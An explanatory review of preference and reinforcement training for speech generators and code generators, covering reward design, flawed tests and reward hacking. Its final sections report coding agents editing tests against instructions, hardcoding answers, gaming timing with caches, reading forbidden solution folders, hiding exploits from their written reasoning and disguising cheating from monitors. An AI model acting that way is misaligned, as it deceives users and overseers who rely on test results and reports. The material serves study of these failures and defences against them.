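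## How is a speech generator tuned when no metric captures natural delivery?

Developers of speech generators can automatically check whether a clip contains the right words, sounds like the right person and is free of noise. They have no reliable automatic check for *prosody*, the pitch, stress, rhythm and pauses that make speech sound natural. Training only on what they can check may make speech clearer but duller. The main alternative is to ask people to listen and judge.

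### Speech as a sequence of tokens

Many text-to-speech models produce speech much as a chat model writes text, by predicting one token at a time. An encoder converts recordings into *speech tokens*, each chosen from a fixed list and covering a fraction of a second. The generator receives a text and usually a short voice sample, then predicts the speech tokens, which a second network turns into sound. *JoyVoice* (2025), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a model that uses 12.5 or 25 tokens per second, so ten seconds of speech can take as few as 125 tokens.

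Because the generator gives every token a probability, DPO works almost as it does for text, without the approximations that diffusion models need. But it compares token sequences, not the sound that listeners hear. A recording must also pass through the encoder before it can serve as a preferred example, and it may lose some quality in the process.

### What the automatic signals measure

To measure accuracy, researchers transcribe the clip with a speech recognizer and compare the transcript with the text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text, and the character error rate is the same ratio for characters. For speaker similarity, a network trained to recognize speakers turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike the voices are. For audio quality, other networks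 predict the average rating a panel of listeners would give.

Developers can build preference pairs from these signals without human listeners. JoyVoice generates several clips of each text and marks every clip with no transcription errors as preferred over every clip with at least one. If three of eight clips have no errors, this gives 15 pairs. In a two-stage version of the model, training on such pairs cut the character error rate on a Chinese test from 1.13% to 0.73%.

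Real recordings scored 1.26% on the same test, so the recognizer made more mistakes with people than with either version of the model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from speech that is easier for the recognizer but not necessarily clearer to people. The pairs also never compare two error-free clips, so a lively reading and a flat one count equally if neither has errors. The review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) reports that an earlier system, Seed-TTS, lowered its word error rate by slowing down and over-articulating, which made it sound less natural.

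### Clearer words, flatter speech

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found a more severe version of this problem in a model for Korean call centers. They had trained the model on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. They next applied GRPO with the reward

R = 1 / (0.6/C + 0.4/L),

where C falls from 1 toward 0 as the character error rate rises, and L falls in the same way as the recognizer becomes less certain of the text. This weighted harmonic mean punishes a clip that does badly on either part. If C is 1 and L is 0.5, the reward is 0.71, while an ordinary weighted average would be 0.8. Nothing in the formula depends directly on pitch or timing.

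GRPO made the model more accurate, but its pitch varied less and listeners found it monotonous. Shin and colleagues then added speaker similarity to the reward, hoping to bring back some variation. The new model often failed to stop after finishing the text, and its error rate rose above 40%.

They instead used DPO in three rounds. In each round, they generated new clips with the current model, collected 200 human choices between clips, and trained with the current model as the reference. The table shows the results on 50 call-center phrases, alongside those of three commercial systems.

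| System | Character error (%) | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |
| Supertone | 2.98 | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs | 4.74 | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91 | 849 |

The ratings come from 27 people, who cast 596 votes on which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow. The untuned model scored 396 points above the GRPO model, so it should win about 91% of their comparisons. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Listeners even gave a higher rating to the model that failed to stop than to the monotonous one, probably because they were asked about delivery, not accuracy.

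The evidence that DPO improved the model is much weaker. Rounds one and three scored below the untuned model, although the paper describes round one as a rise. Round two scored 40 points higher than the untuned model, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. But each of the nine systems took part in only about 130 comparisons, so its win rate is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points. All three rounds also produced more transcription errors than the untuned model. Because DPO started from the untuned model, the experiment shows that human choices can avoid the collapse, but not that they can repair a model that has already become monotonous.

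### Adding delivery to the reward

Later systems try to put prosody into an automatic reward. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) adds terms for varied output and plausible pauses, and *EmphTTS* (2026) adds one for emphasis. For character role-play, *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) rewards a style close to a reference performance. Here too, rewarding only accuracy gave flat speech, and rewarding only style produced wrong words. The reward therefore drops to zero when the character error rate passes a set limit, which prevents what the paper calls "expressive gibberish".

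However, a measurable difference in prosody may not matter to listeners. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) tested a score that measures how far a clip's prosody is from that of human recordings. Choosing clips by this score reduced the distance from 2.28 to 1.71, but people preferred the clip that scored closer to human recordings in only 8 of 16 pairs. Sixteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate preference, but the result gives no reason to train on the score.

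Learned scores can also be hacked. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a model trained on an emotion score could raise that score by producing acoustic artifacts, without expressing any more real emotion.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested the widely used quality predictors. On older synthetic speech with audible flaws, a predictor called SCOREQ matched listeners' choice of clip 91% of the time. On clean speech from four commercial systems, SCOREQ matched their choice 50% of the time and the best predictor 53%, about as often as picking the longer clip did.

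The listeners hardly agreed with each other on the clean clips either. Fifteen people judged each pair, and when Asonitis and colleagues split them randomly into two groups, the groups' majorities matched only 53% of the time, so even a better predictor would have little shared preference to learn. Shin and colleagues' listeners compared clips that differed much more, so human choices are probably more useful for catching a serious loss of prosody than for choosing between two good voices.

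The predictors did more damage when used as rewards. When Asonitis and colleagues trained a model on SCOREQ alone, that score rose almost to its best possible value while the speech degenerated into padding. The model's Elo rating from listeners fell from 2098 to 1675, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Training on an equal mix of word error and two other quality predictors avoided the collapse, but the resulting rating of 2125 was not a clear improvement over the original 2098, given an uncertainty of about 100 points.

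### Expert speech as the preferred example

Since good speech already exists in recordings, developers could skip the judging and always prefer a recording to the model's own attempt. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* As "experts", they used recordings from the LibriTTS dataset and the output of a stronger generator, Qwen3-TTS, rather than human judges. For each text, they automatically preferred the expert clip to one from the model in training.

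They compared DPO with three other losses. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. APO-zero and NCA score the preferred and rejected clips separately, instead of using only the gap between them. The table gives the word error rate of one model, CosyVoice, after training directly on the expert clips. The rate was 3.87% before training.

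| Loss | Recordings preferred (%) | Qwen3-TTS preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59 | 3.27 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 3.22 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.32 |
| NCA | 3.76 | 3.62 |

Synthetic speech helped under every loss, while real recordings made the model worse under two of them and barely helped under the others. The encoder may explain part of the difference. After both were converted to CosyVoice's tokens and back, the recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility, while the synthetic speech from Qwen kept nearly all of its own.

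The model's probability of producing the expert speech poorly predicted the word error rate. DPO lowered this probability with both sources, but the error rate rose with one and fell with the other. DPO was also much more sensitive to β than APO-zero. With recordings as the preferred clips, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's error rate to 29.8%, while APO-zero's stayed at 3.8%.

Vu and colleagues also tried training first on clips that began with the expert's tokens and continued with the model's own, then on full expert clips. For DPO with recordings, this reduced the error from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still worse than with no training. Their main comparisons use word error, speaker similarity and predicted quality, so they test whether expert speech makes a model clearer, but not whether it makes its delivery more natural.

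### Winning on several measures at once

Another way to build pairs is to require one clip to win on every available measure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration* for models that clean up noisy, echoing or distorted recordings. A clip had to score higher than its rival on predicted listening quality, signal quality, closeness to the original content and speaker similarity. If the four measures were unrelated, only one random pair in eight would have a clip that won on all of them. The rule discards many pairs, including those in which one clip sounds cleaner but less like the speaker.

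Training on pairs chosen by a single measure improved that measure but often left others unchanged or worse. For example, choosing pairs only for speaker similarity slightly lowered signal quality, while choosing them by all four measures improved all four. The same measures were used to select the pairs and grade the results, so the listening tests are better evidence. In those tests, across three types of model, people preferred the tuned version in 36% to 55% of comparisons and the untuned one in 9% to 24%, with ties in the rest.

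Zhang and colleagues also tried using the original clean recording as the winner of every pair. The model they tested this way collapsed, because it could keep widening the gap between winner and loser by making everything but the recording less likely. Models learned best from pairs of their own outputs. Shin and colleagues' listeners also compared pairs of the model's own outputs, which may be one reason training on a few hundred of their choices did no great damage.

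The four-way rule is less certain to protect prosody in text-to-speech, because it only blocks trade-offs between measured qualities. A recording being restored already contains the speaker's pitch and pauses, but a text-to-speech model has to invent them, and a flat reading could win on all four measures.

### Speech that suits the listener

The user's text determines what a speech generator says, so the model's helpfulness depends on how it says it. Listeners should be able to understand the speech, and it should sound natural and suit the situation. For *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) created clips that failed in specific ways, such as a euphoric reading of "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight". That reading could have every word correct and clean audio, but its tone would still be wrong for the sentence.

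Three professional linguists judged each clip on ten aspects. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.82 on whether words were stressed on the right syllable but only 0.46 on expressiveness. Neither quality predictors nor language models that accept audio caught the errors reliably.

Raters need a context to judge whether speech sounds natural. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) compares instructions to rate how human-like a clip sounds, how natural it is as native speech, and how natural it is as non-native speech. An accent could lower a clip's rating as native speech and raise its rating as non-native speech, so a reward model trained on such ratings would depend on the wording of the instructions.

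Specialists may know what a situation calls for, but they aren't always the audience. For generated audio in general, *TTA-Bench* (2025) found that professional and ordinary raters differed significantly on four of five qualities. Professionals consistently gave lower scores for enjoyment.

In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked healthcare professionals to record Cantonese texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once like a newsreader, because older adults tire quickly when comparing clips. They trained a reward model to prefer the first style and used a separate reward to check pronunciation. Eight people aged 66 to 83 then rated the results from 1 to 5.

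Training the model only to imitate the professionals' recordings raised its average rating from 2.53 to 3.55. GRPO then lowered it to 2.70. The professionals had spoken slowly, and the model exaggerated this by inserting pauses. Despite a KL penalty, its clips averaged 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 in the recordings. Han and colleagues fixed this by repeatedly adding the model's own clips to the reward model's training data, with most of them ranked below the professionals' speech. The final version scored 3.78.

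The professionals' recordings scored only 3.45. With eight listeners, that difference may not be reliable, but it suggests that expert speech is better treated as a starting point than as the standard. The older listeners' ratings also showed that the pauses were excessive, though the original reward model had scored speech with those pauses above the professionals' recordings.

### Using a voice without permission

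A speech generator can do harm through its words or its voice. A service can screen the words before it generates any audio, much as a chat service screens text, but the voice is harder to screen. For example, "I've had an accident and need money" is harmless in a radio play but fraudulent in a phone call that imitates someone's daughter.

Rewarding a speech generator for speaker similarity helps an impostor as much as it helps an actor who has licensed their voice or a patient who recorded theirs before losing it. Listeners can't tell from a clip whether the speaker consented. Better prosody can also help the impostor, since a worried tone and well-placed pauses make a fraudulent call more believable.

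The similarity score often comes from a speaker-verification network, which is built to check whether two recordings come from the same person. Training a speech model to raise this score therefore teaches it to pass a kind of identity check. In JoyVoice's tests, real recordings scored 0.755 for similarity and the tuned two-stage model scored 0.786. By this measure, the imitations were at least as convincing as the real recordings, so a bank that recognizes callers by voice could be at risk.

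Editing real recordings raises the same problem. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) uses GRPO to make changed words blend into the surrounding speech, so that nobody notices the edit. A podcaster could use the method to correct a misread date, and someone else could use it to change what a politician said.

Before cloning a voice, a service could check permission by asking the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud and comparing that recording with the sample to be cloned. This would stop someone who has only an old recording, unless they generated the sentence with another cloning tool. The check relies on the same kind of similarity score that developers use as a reward, so it becomes less reliable as cloning improves.

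A stricter service could offer only voices from actors under contract, but it would turn away people who want to preserve their own voices. It could also use the similarity score to refuse samples that closely match anyone on a list of people who have objected. That would protect public figures better than private individuals, who may not know the list exists, and it would sometimes block a person who merely sounds like someone on it.

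## How are code generators trained on test results?

A developer can check a program by running it, so code generators have a training signal that speech and image generators mostly lack. A *unit test* pairs an input with its expected output, such as the list 3, 1, 2 with the sorted list 1, 2, 3. The computer runs the generated program on the input and compares the result with the expected output, so nobody has to rate the program.

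Developers can pair a program that passes its tests with one that fails them and train the model on the pair with DPO, or they can use passing as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines the usual verifiable reward for code, which a program earns only if it produces the expected output on every test. The reward doesn't depend on how the program is written, which suits code because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

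### From single programs to whole projects

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) scored a program −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. A single score doesn't show which part of a program went wrong, so they trained a second network to predict the test result and used it to estimate the value of each token.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, built preference pairs without any ready-made tests. For each task, a language model wrote 15 programs and a set of tests. Neither could be trusted, so the researchers used each to score the other. Every program and test starts with a score of 1, and each round updates a program's score to

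(1 − d) × its old score + d × (sum of the scores of the tests it passes).

A test's score changes in the same way, based on the scores of the programs that pass it. Suppose programs A and B pass only test 1, program C passes only test 2, and every score starts at 1. With d = 0.5, the first round raises test 1 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. The second round raises A and B to 1.25, while C stays at 1. Pairing high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones produced 93,000 pairs, and building the whole dataset cost about $80. But the same model wrote the programs and the tests, so if it usually misreads a task in the same way, programs that share the misreading can score higher than correct ones.

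Zhang and colleagues also found that training only on correct programs made incorrect ones more likely too. That is a reason to train on pairs of correct and incorrect programs even for pass-or-fail tasks, where Askell and colleagues had found that learning from comparisons had little advantage over imitation.

By 2025, researchers were applying preference training to coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) compares whole trajectories and encourages variety, because an earlier method had made agents' attempts too similar. It avoids reinforcement learning mainly to save computation. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described reinforcement learning on whole software projects, with hundreds of thousands of tasks available.

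### Building a task from a real project

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that creates tasks from pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, often made in response to a bug report. The report becomes the instruction for the task, and a language model splits the change into the fix and the tests that came with it.

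An AI agent then adds the tests to the old code, installs whatever the project needs, and writes a script that reports a pass or a fail. The script must report a fail on the code before the fix and a pass on the code after it. If it doesn't, the agent is shown the result and tries again. Retrying raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on pull requests held out for testing.

A script could meet this requirement without running the project, by searching the source files for a line from the fix. It would reject every other correct solution and accept a broken one that contained the line. A second check therefore looks for such scripts and rejects them while the agent is still working. On 320 test pull requests, even Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart in 85% of cases, but only 78% also passed this check.

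Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests and built 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects. During reinforcement learning, the model is given a task's instruction and the old code, edits the project, and receives a reward if the test script passes.

### False positives and false negatives

Tests can pass an incorrect program (a *false positive*) or fail a correct one (a *false negative*).

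Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, −1, 4]. One generated program removes repeated numbers before sorting. It passes both tests because neither list has duplicates, but it turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. If GRPO samples two correct programs, this faulty one and one that crashes, the three that pass each get an advantage of about +0.6, so training reinforces the faulty program as strongly as the correct ones.

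A false negative occurs when a test rejects a correct program. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and a test expects Ana before Ben although both are 30. A program that puts Ben first is also correct, but it gets no reward.

Real false positives can be harder to spot. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a task to find how far each lantern must shine to light a whole street. A generated program checked the gaps between lanterns and the far end of the street but did not check the near end, and it still passed every public test. With lanterns at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10, it returned 1 instead of 8. To catch such bugs, they train a model to read a program and write a test that breaks it. The model gets a reward only if the test's expected output is correct and the test exposes a bug.

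*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) measured the harm from flawed problems by mixing them into the training data. Both kinds of error could make training settle early on a poor policy or collapse. When the mixture included problems with weak tests, accuracy on a separate test set dropped suddenly partway through training.

Human screening doesn't remove all these errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a widely used set of repository tasks that people had already checked. The audit covered 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. This means at least 16% of the whole benchmark had this flaw.

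### Filtering out bad tasks

A script that fails before the original programmer's fix and passes afterward may still reject other solutions, and the instruction may not contain enough information to find any solution. The Qwen team's later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), gives examples. One instruction consisted of the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required two unrelated operators. Another instruction referred to comments in a private Slack channel, and one test required a message with a spelling mistake.

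To find such tasks, the team built a judge from a language model that can explore the project and run commands. It assesses whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it, by majority of three votes. The team gave it a few examples and the original fix to consult, then compared its answers with human labels. Every task it labeled clear was clear (100% precision), and it identified 83% of the clear tasks (83% recall). Judging whether the tests matched the instruction was harder. Recall was 87%, but precision was 76%, so about a quarter of the tasks it accepted as matching had mismatched tests.

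Reinforcement learning on the tasks that passed this imperfect filter gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A developer who keeps only the hardest tasks will therefore collect many that can't be solved because they are faulty.

### Which function was wrong?

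Test results can be an imprecise training signal even when they are correct, because they apply to the whole program. If one wrong line makes a program fail, training also makes its correct functions less likely. Working out which parts of a program made it pass or fail is called *credit assignment*.

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) label each function by its own test results. In their method, STEP-KTODER, a strong model rewrites a known solution as several functions and writes test inputs for each. The researchers run the known solution to get the expected outputs. The model being trained then gets the function names and descriptions and writes the code. To test one of its functions, the researchers insert it into the known solution, so the other functions can't cause a failure.

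These labels mark single outputs as good or bad, so the method uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs. Let r be log[π(y)/ref(y)], the change in an output's log probability since the start of training, and let z be an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With equal weights for good and bad outputs, the KTO loss is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good output,

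1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad output.

STEP-KTODER applies this loss to the whole program and to the tokens of each function, then adds the whole-program loss to the average of the function losses. In a failing program with one faulty function, both losses lower that function's probability. For the correct functions, the whole-program loss lowers the probability and the function loss raises it, so the two effects partly cancel.

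The labels seem to locate the faults. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labeled faulty with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labeled correct repaired 1.2%.

They also tried labels from GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests but couldn't run them. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved on two hard benchmarks after each kind of training.

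| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| STEP-KTODER, labels from running tests | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER, labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 9.5 | 11.2 |

The gain over ordinary KTO is only about one percentage point, but it appeared in all three runs with different random seeds. Training on model-written labels gave a worse result on BigCodeBench Hard than no further training. GPT-5.4 mini recognized 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the working ones. Working functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1 in the training data, so at these rates more than half of its "faulty" labels would be wrong.

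### Rewarding speed

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a correct program that takes an hour earns as much as one that takes a second. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with 21,000 additional pairs of faster and slower programs. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, put speed into the reward for reinforcement learning. Each of their tasks comes with a simple baseline program and a faster one by a human expert. The main part of a correct program's reward is the share of the gap it closes,

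(baseline time − program time) / (baseline time − expert time),

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds gets 0.75. It also gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline, and matching the expert would add another 0.10.

Every correct program, however slow, earns at least 0.15, which is more than any failed program earns. Failed programs earn between −0.05, when the output contains no usable code, and 0.10, when the program runs but gives a wrong answer. As with Le and colleagues' scale, these different rewards mean that failures can be compared during training even when no program in a group is correct.

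Jing and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B with each of several rewards and tested each copy on 306 new tasks. The table gives the percentage of all 306 tasks on which each copy's program met each standard.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline | Correct and at least as fast as expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 |
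| Run time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 |
| RLPF | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 |

The model trained with RLPF solved only 14 more tasks than the one trained on correctness alone, a difference that could be due to chance, but it beat the baseline on 45 more. The speed gains carried over only modestly to another benchmark. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, its programs became 3.9% faster on average.

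Jing and colleagues call run time "a fragile reward". It is meaningless for an incorrect program, which can finish almost instantly by skipping the work. Saving one second may also be trivial on one task and large on another, so they compare each program with a baseline and an expert solution for the same task.

Run time also depends on what else the computer is doing. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, retimed unchanged programs on the machines that were running the training. Each program's speed ranking among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points. GRPO can magnify such noise because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If three equally fast programs score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.51 because the machine was briefly less busy, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.7, the same as the only right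 answer in a group of four would get.

Chambon and colleagues moved the timing to separate machines and added larger inputs, because the original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average. They then rewarded programs for how their speed ranked among human solutions. With one 32-billion-parameter model, 50.4% of programs were both correct and in the faster half of that ranking, compared with 30.7% after training on correctness alone. Overall correctness stayed about the same.

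### What a pass establishes

A passed test shows that a program meets its specification on one input, provided the expected output is right. There are ten billion possible lists of ten digits, so a thousand tests would cover at most one in ten million of them. Programs usually treat similar inputs alike, so a sorting program that handles duplicates, negative numbers and an empty list will probably handle most other lists, but the tests don't prove that it will.

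Developers can estimate how much a set of tests would miss by deliberately breaking correct programs. Nechnech and colleagues made 27,958 small changes to working functions, such as reversing a comparison, and their tests caught 92.6% of the changes. Some of the others may have been harmless, but the tests also had real gaps. For example, the only usable test for a function that matches left and right shoes was an empty list, so a wrong version passed.

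Training on test results makes passing the tests even weaker evidence that a program is correct, because it favors any program that passes, including those that fit the tests without solving the task. Even tests covering every possible input would check only what the specification asks for, so a program could pass them all and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

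## What do code generators do when only passing tests is rewarded?

Code generators usually try to solve the task, but some exploit the tests instead, especially when they can't pass them legitimately. A program may give the right answers to the tests the model could see and fail on everything else. An agent working on a whole project may edit the tests or the script that runs them, or find the original programmer's fix and copy it. If the reward includes speed, a program can also manipulate the timing.

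Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, found that a model they were training to write faster programs gamed the speed measurement. They measured speed by counting processor instructions, which vary less than run time. Among the correct programs for a task, the slowest earned a reward of 1 and the fastest earned up to 2, depending on the size of its lead. Their script ran each program several times and averaged the counts to make them more stable. The model exploited the repeated runs by adding a cache, which stores a program's answers and returns them later without repeating the work.

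Suppose two programs use the same method, which takes a million instructions to solve a problem, and the script runs each program ten times on the same input. The program without a cache averages a million instructions per run. The one with a cache does the work once and then looks up its answer, so it averages little more than 100,000. If these are the only correct programs, the first gets a reward of 1 and the second about 2, although they would be equally slow on a new input. Caching is often good programming, and it became an exploit here only because the script repeated the input without clearing the program's memory.

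The same model answered a Fibonacci task with a table that stopped at the thirtieth number, which was enough to pass the tests. Feng and colleagues give no rates for either behavior.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, which made cheating easy to count. They had a language model change the tests in existing tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. If the correct answer was 2, for example, a test might accept only 3. They told agents in the prompt to stop and explain any such conflict and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passed had almost certainly broken the rules.

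GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems with the same kind of flaw. Stricter prompts reduced its cheating much more on short problems than on software projects. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On software projects, the stricter prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents hand a flawed task to a person lowered GPT-5's rate further, from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

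Most of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) can be solved honestly, but the agent can also read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded expected answers into its program 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, but it altered the testing script once. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the three agents hardcoded answers 44%, 33% and 22% of the time, respectively. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three cheated far more often when the tests were faulty.

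Newer models show the same contrast. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's. Roth and colleagues don't specify which version of ImpossibleBench or which prompt they used, so we can't tell from these figures whether cheating has increased since 2025. Gabor and colleagues add that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected. That defense is weaker when the user has explicitly forbidden such corrections.

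For their own benchmark, Roth and colleagues gave each of 89 tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, along with a note describing its contents. Software recorded whether the agent opened or changed the files. The table shows how often the agent did either, in percent, under different instructions.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended shortcuts | There may be a leak | Don't read this folder |
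|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 16.3 |

Developers can give only the general warning about shortcuts when nobody has found the flaw yet. That warning cut the cheating rate roughly in half for four of the models but failed for Gemini. The first column probably overstates cheating, since nobody had told those agents that the folder was off limits. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

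### Programs whose parts don't work together

A program can also pass the visible tests and fail in use without any attempt to cheat. For *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 substantial programs, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined them as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

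The most striking gap came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its expected output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around Codex selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

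Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features that worked alone failed when combined. One database program could join tables, group rows and filter the groups, but it handled each operation in separate code that didn't share information about the columns. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, which looks like a result of poor design rather than cheating.

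The gap therefore includes both exploits and genuine failures, and most of it seems to come from the failures. It was larger for weaker models, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. When agents were shown tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Both gaps should have shrunk if agents had lacked only the right feedback.

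Long projects were the riskiest. The largest gap was 21 points on programs whose reference versions had under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with over 25,000. People are also least likely to read these long programs in full.

### Reading the code and the plan

A code generator can plan to fool its reward, whereas an image generator that oversaturates its pictures has no such plan. Unit tests are exact, so the way to exploit them is to produce the expected output without doing the task, and a language model can reason about this in words before it acts. When Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read a folder's contents, it wrote in its reasoning that the rule didn't mention running the files.

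People who read the code can often recognize the result, too, because a table of stored answers looks nothing like a compiler. On EvilGenie's problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge identified every case that people had confirmed and wrongly flagged one program, although the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. Held-out tests were less reliable. Three of Claude Code's programs passed them using rules of thumb that don't solve the general problem.

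Cheating is harder to detect in large projects. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. One task was to stop a program from using outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required the old names to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and described it as "backward compatibility", which led the monitor to miss the cheating.

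A model's written reasoning may also omit its plan to exploit the tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with a test runner that programs could manipulate. Nothing in the reward favored concealment, but the reasoning still hid or disguised about 30% of the exploits in two of the models and nearly all of them in the other two.

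### Penalizing shortcuts during training

If monitors can recognize shortcuts, developers can penalize them during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team first measured how common shortcuts were by reviewing a Qwen model's attempts at software tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The table shows how often each behavior occurred and how often attempts with that behavior passed.

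| Behavior | Share of attempts (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Writing the fix with the grader in mind | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Altering the testing program | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |

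Only the last two kinds of lookup, for a fix or for the solution itself, were associated with above-average pass rates. The team thinks this is because its precautions had made the other shortcuts less effective. That is plausible, but agents may also take shortcuts more often on harder tasks, which would lower the pass rates even if the shortcuts helped.

The team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It checked the agent's commands, network use, opened files and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalized attempts that matched. Periodically, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts, especially those that had passed or triggered the monitor, and the team added any new shortcuts to the list.

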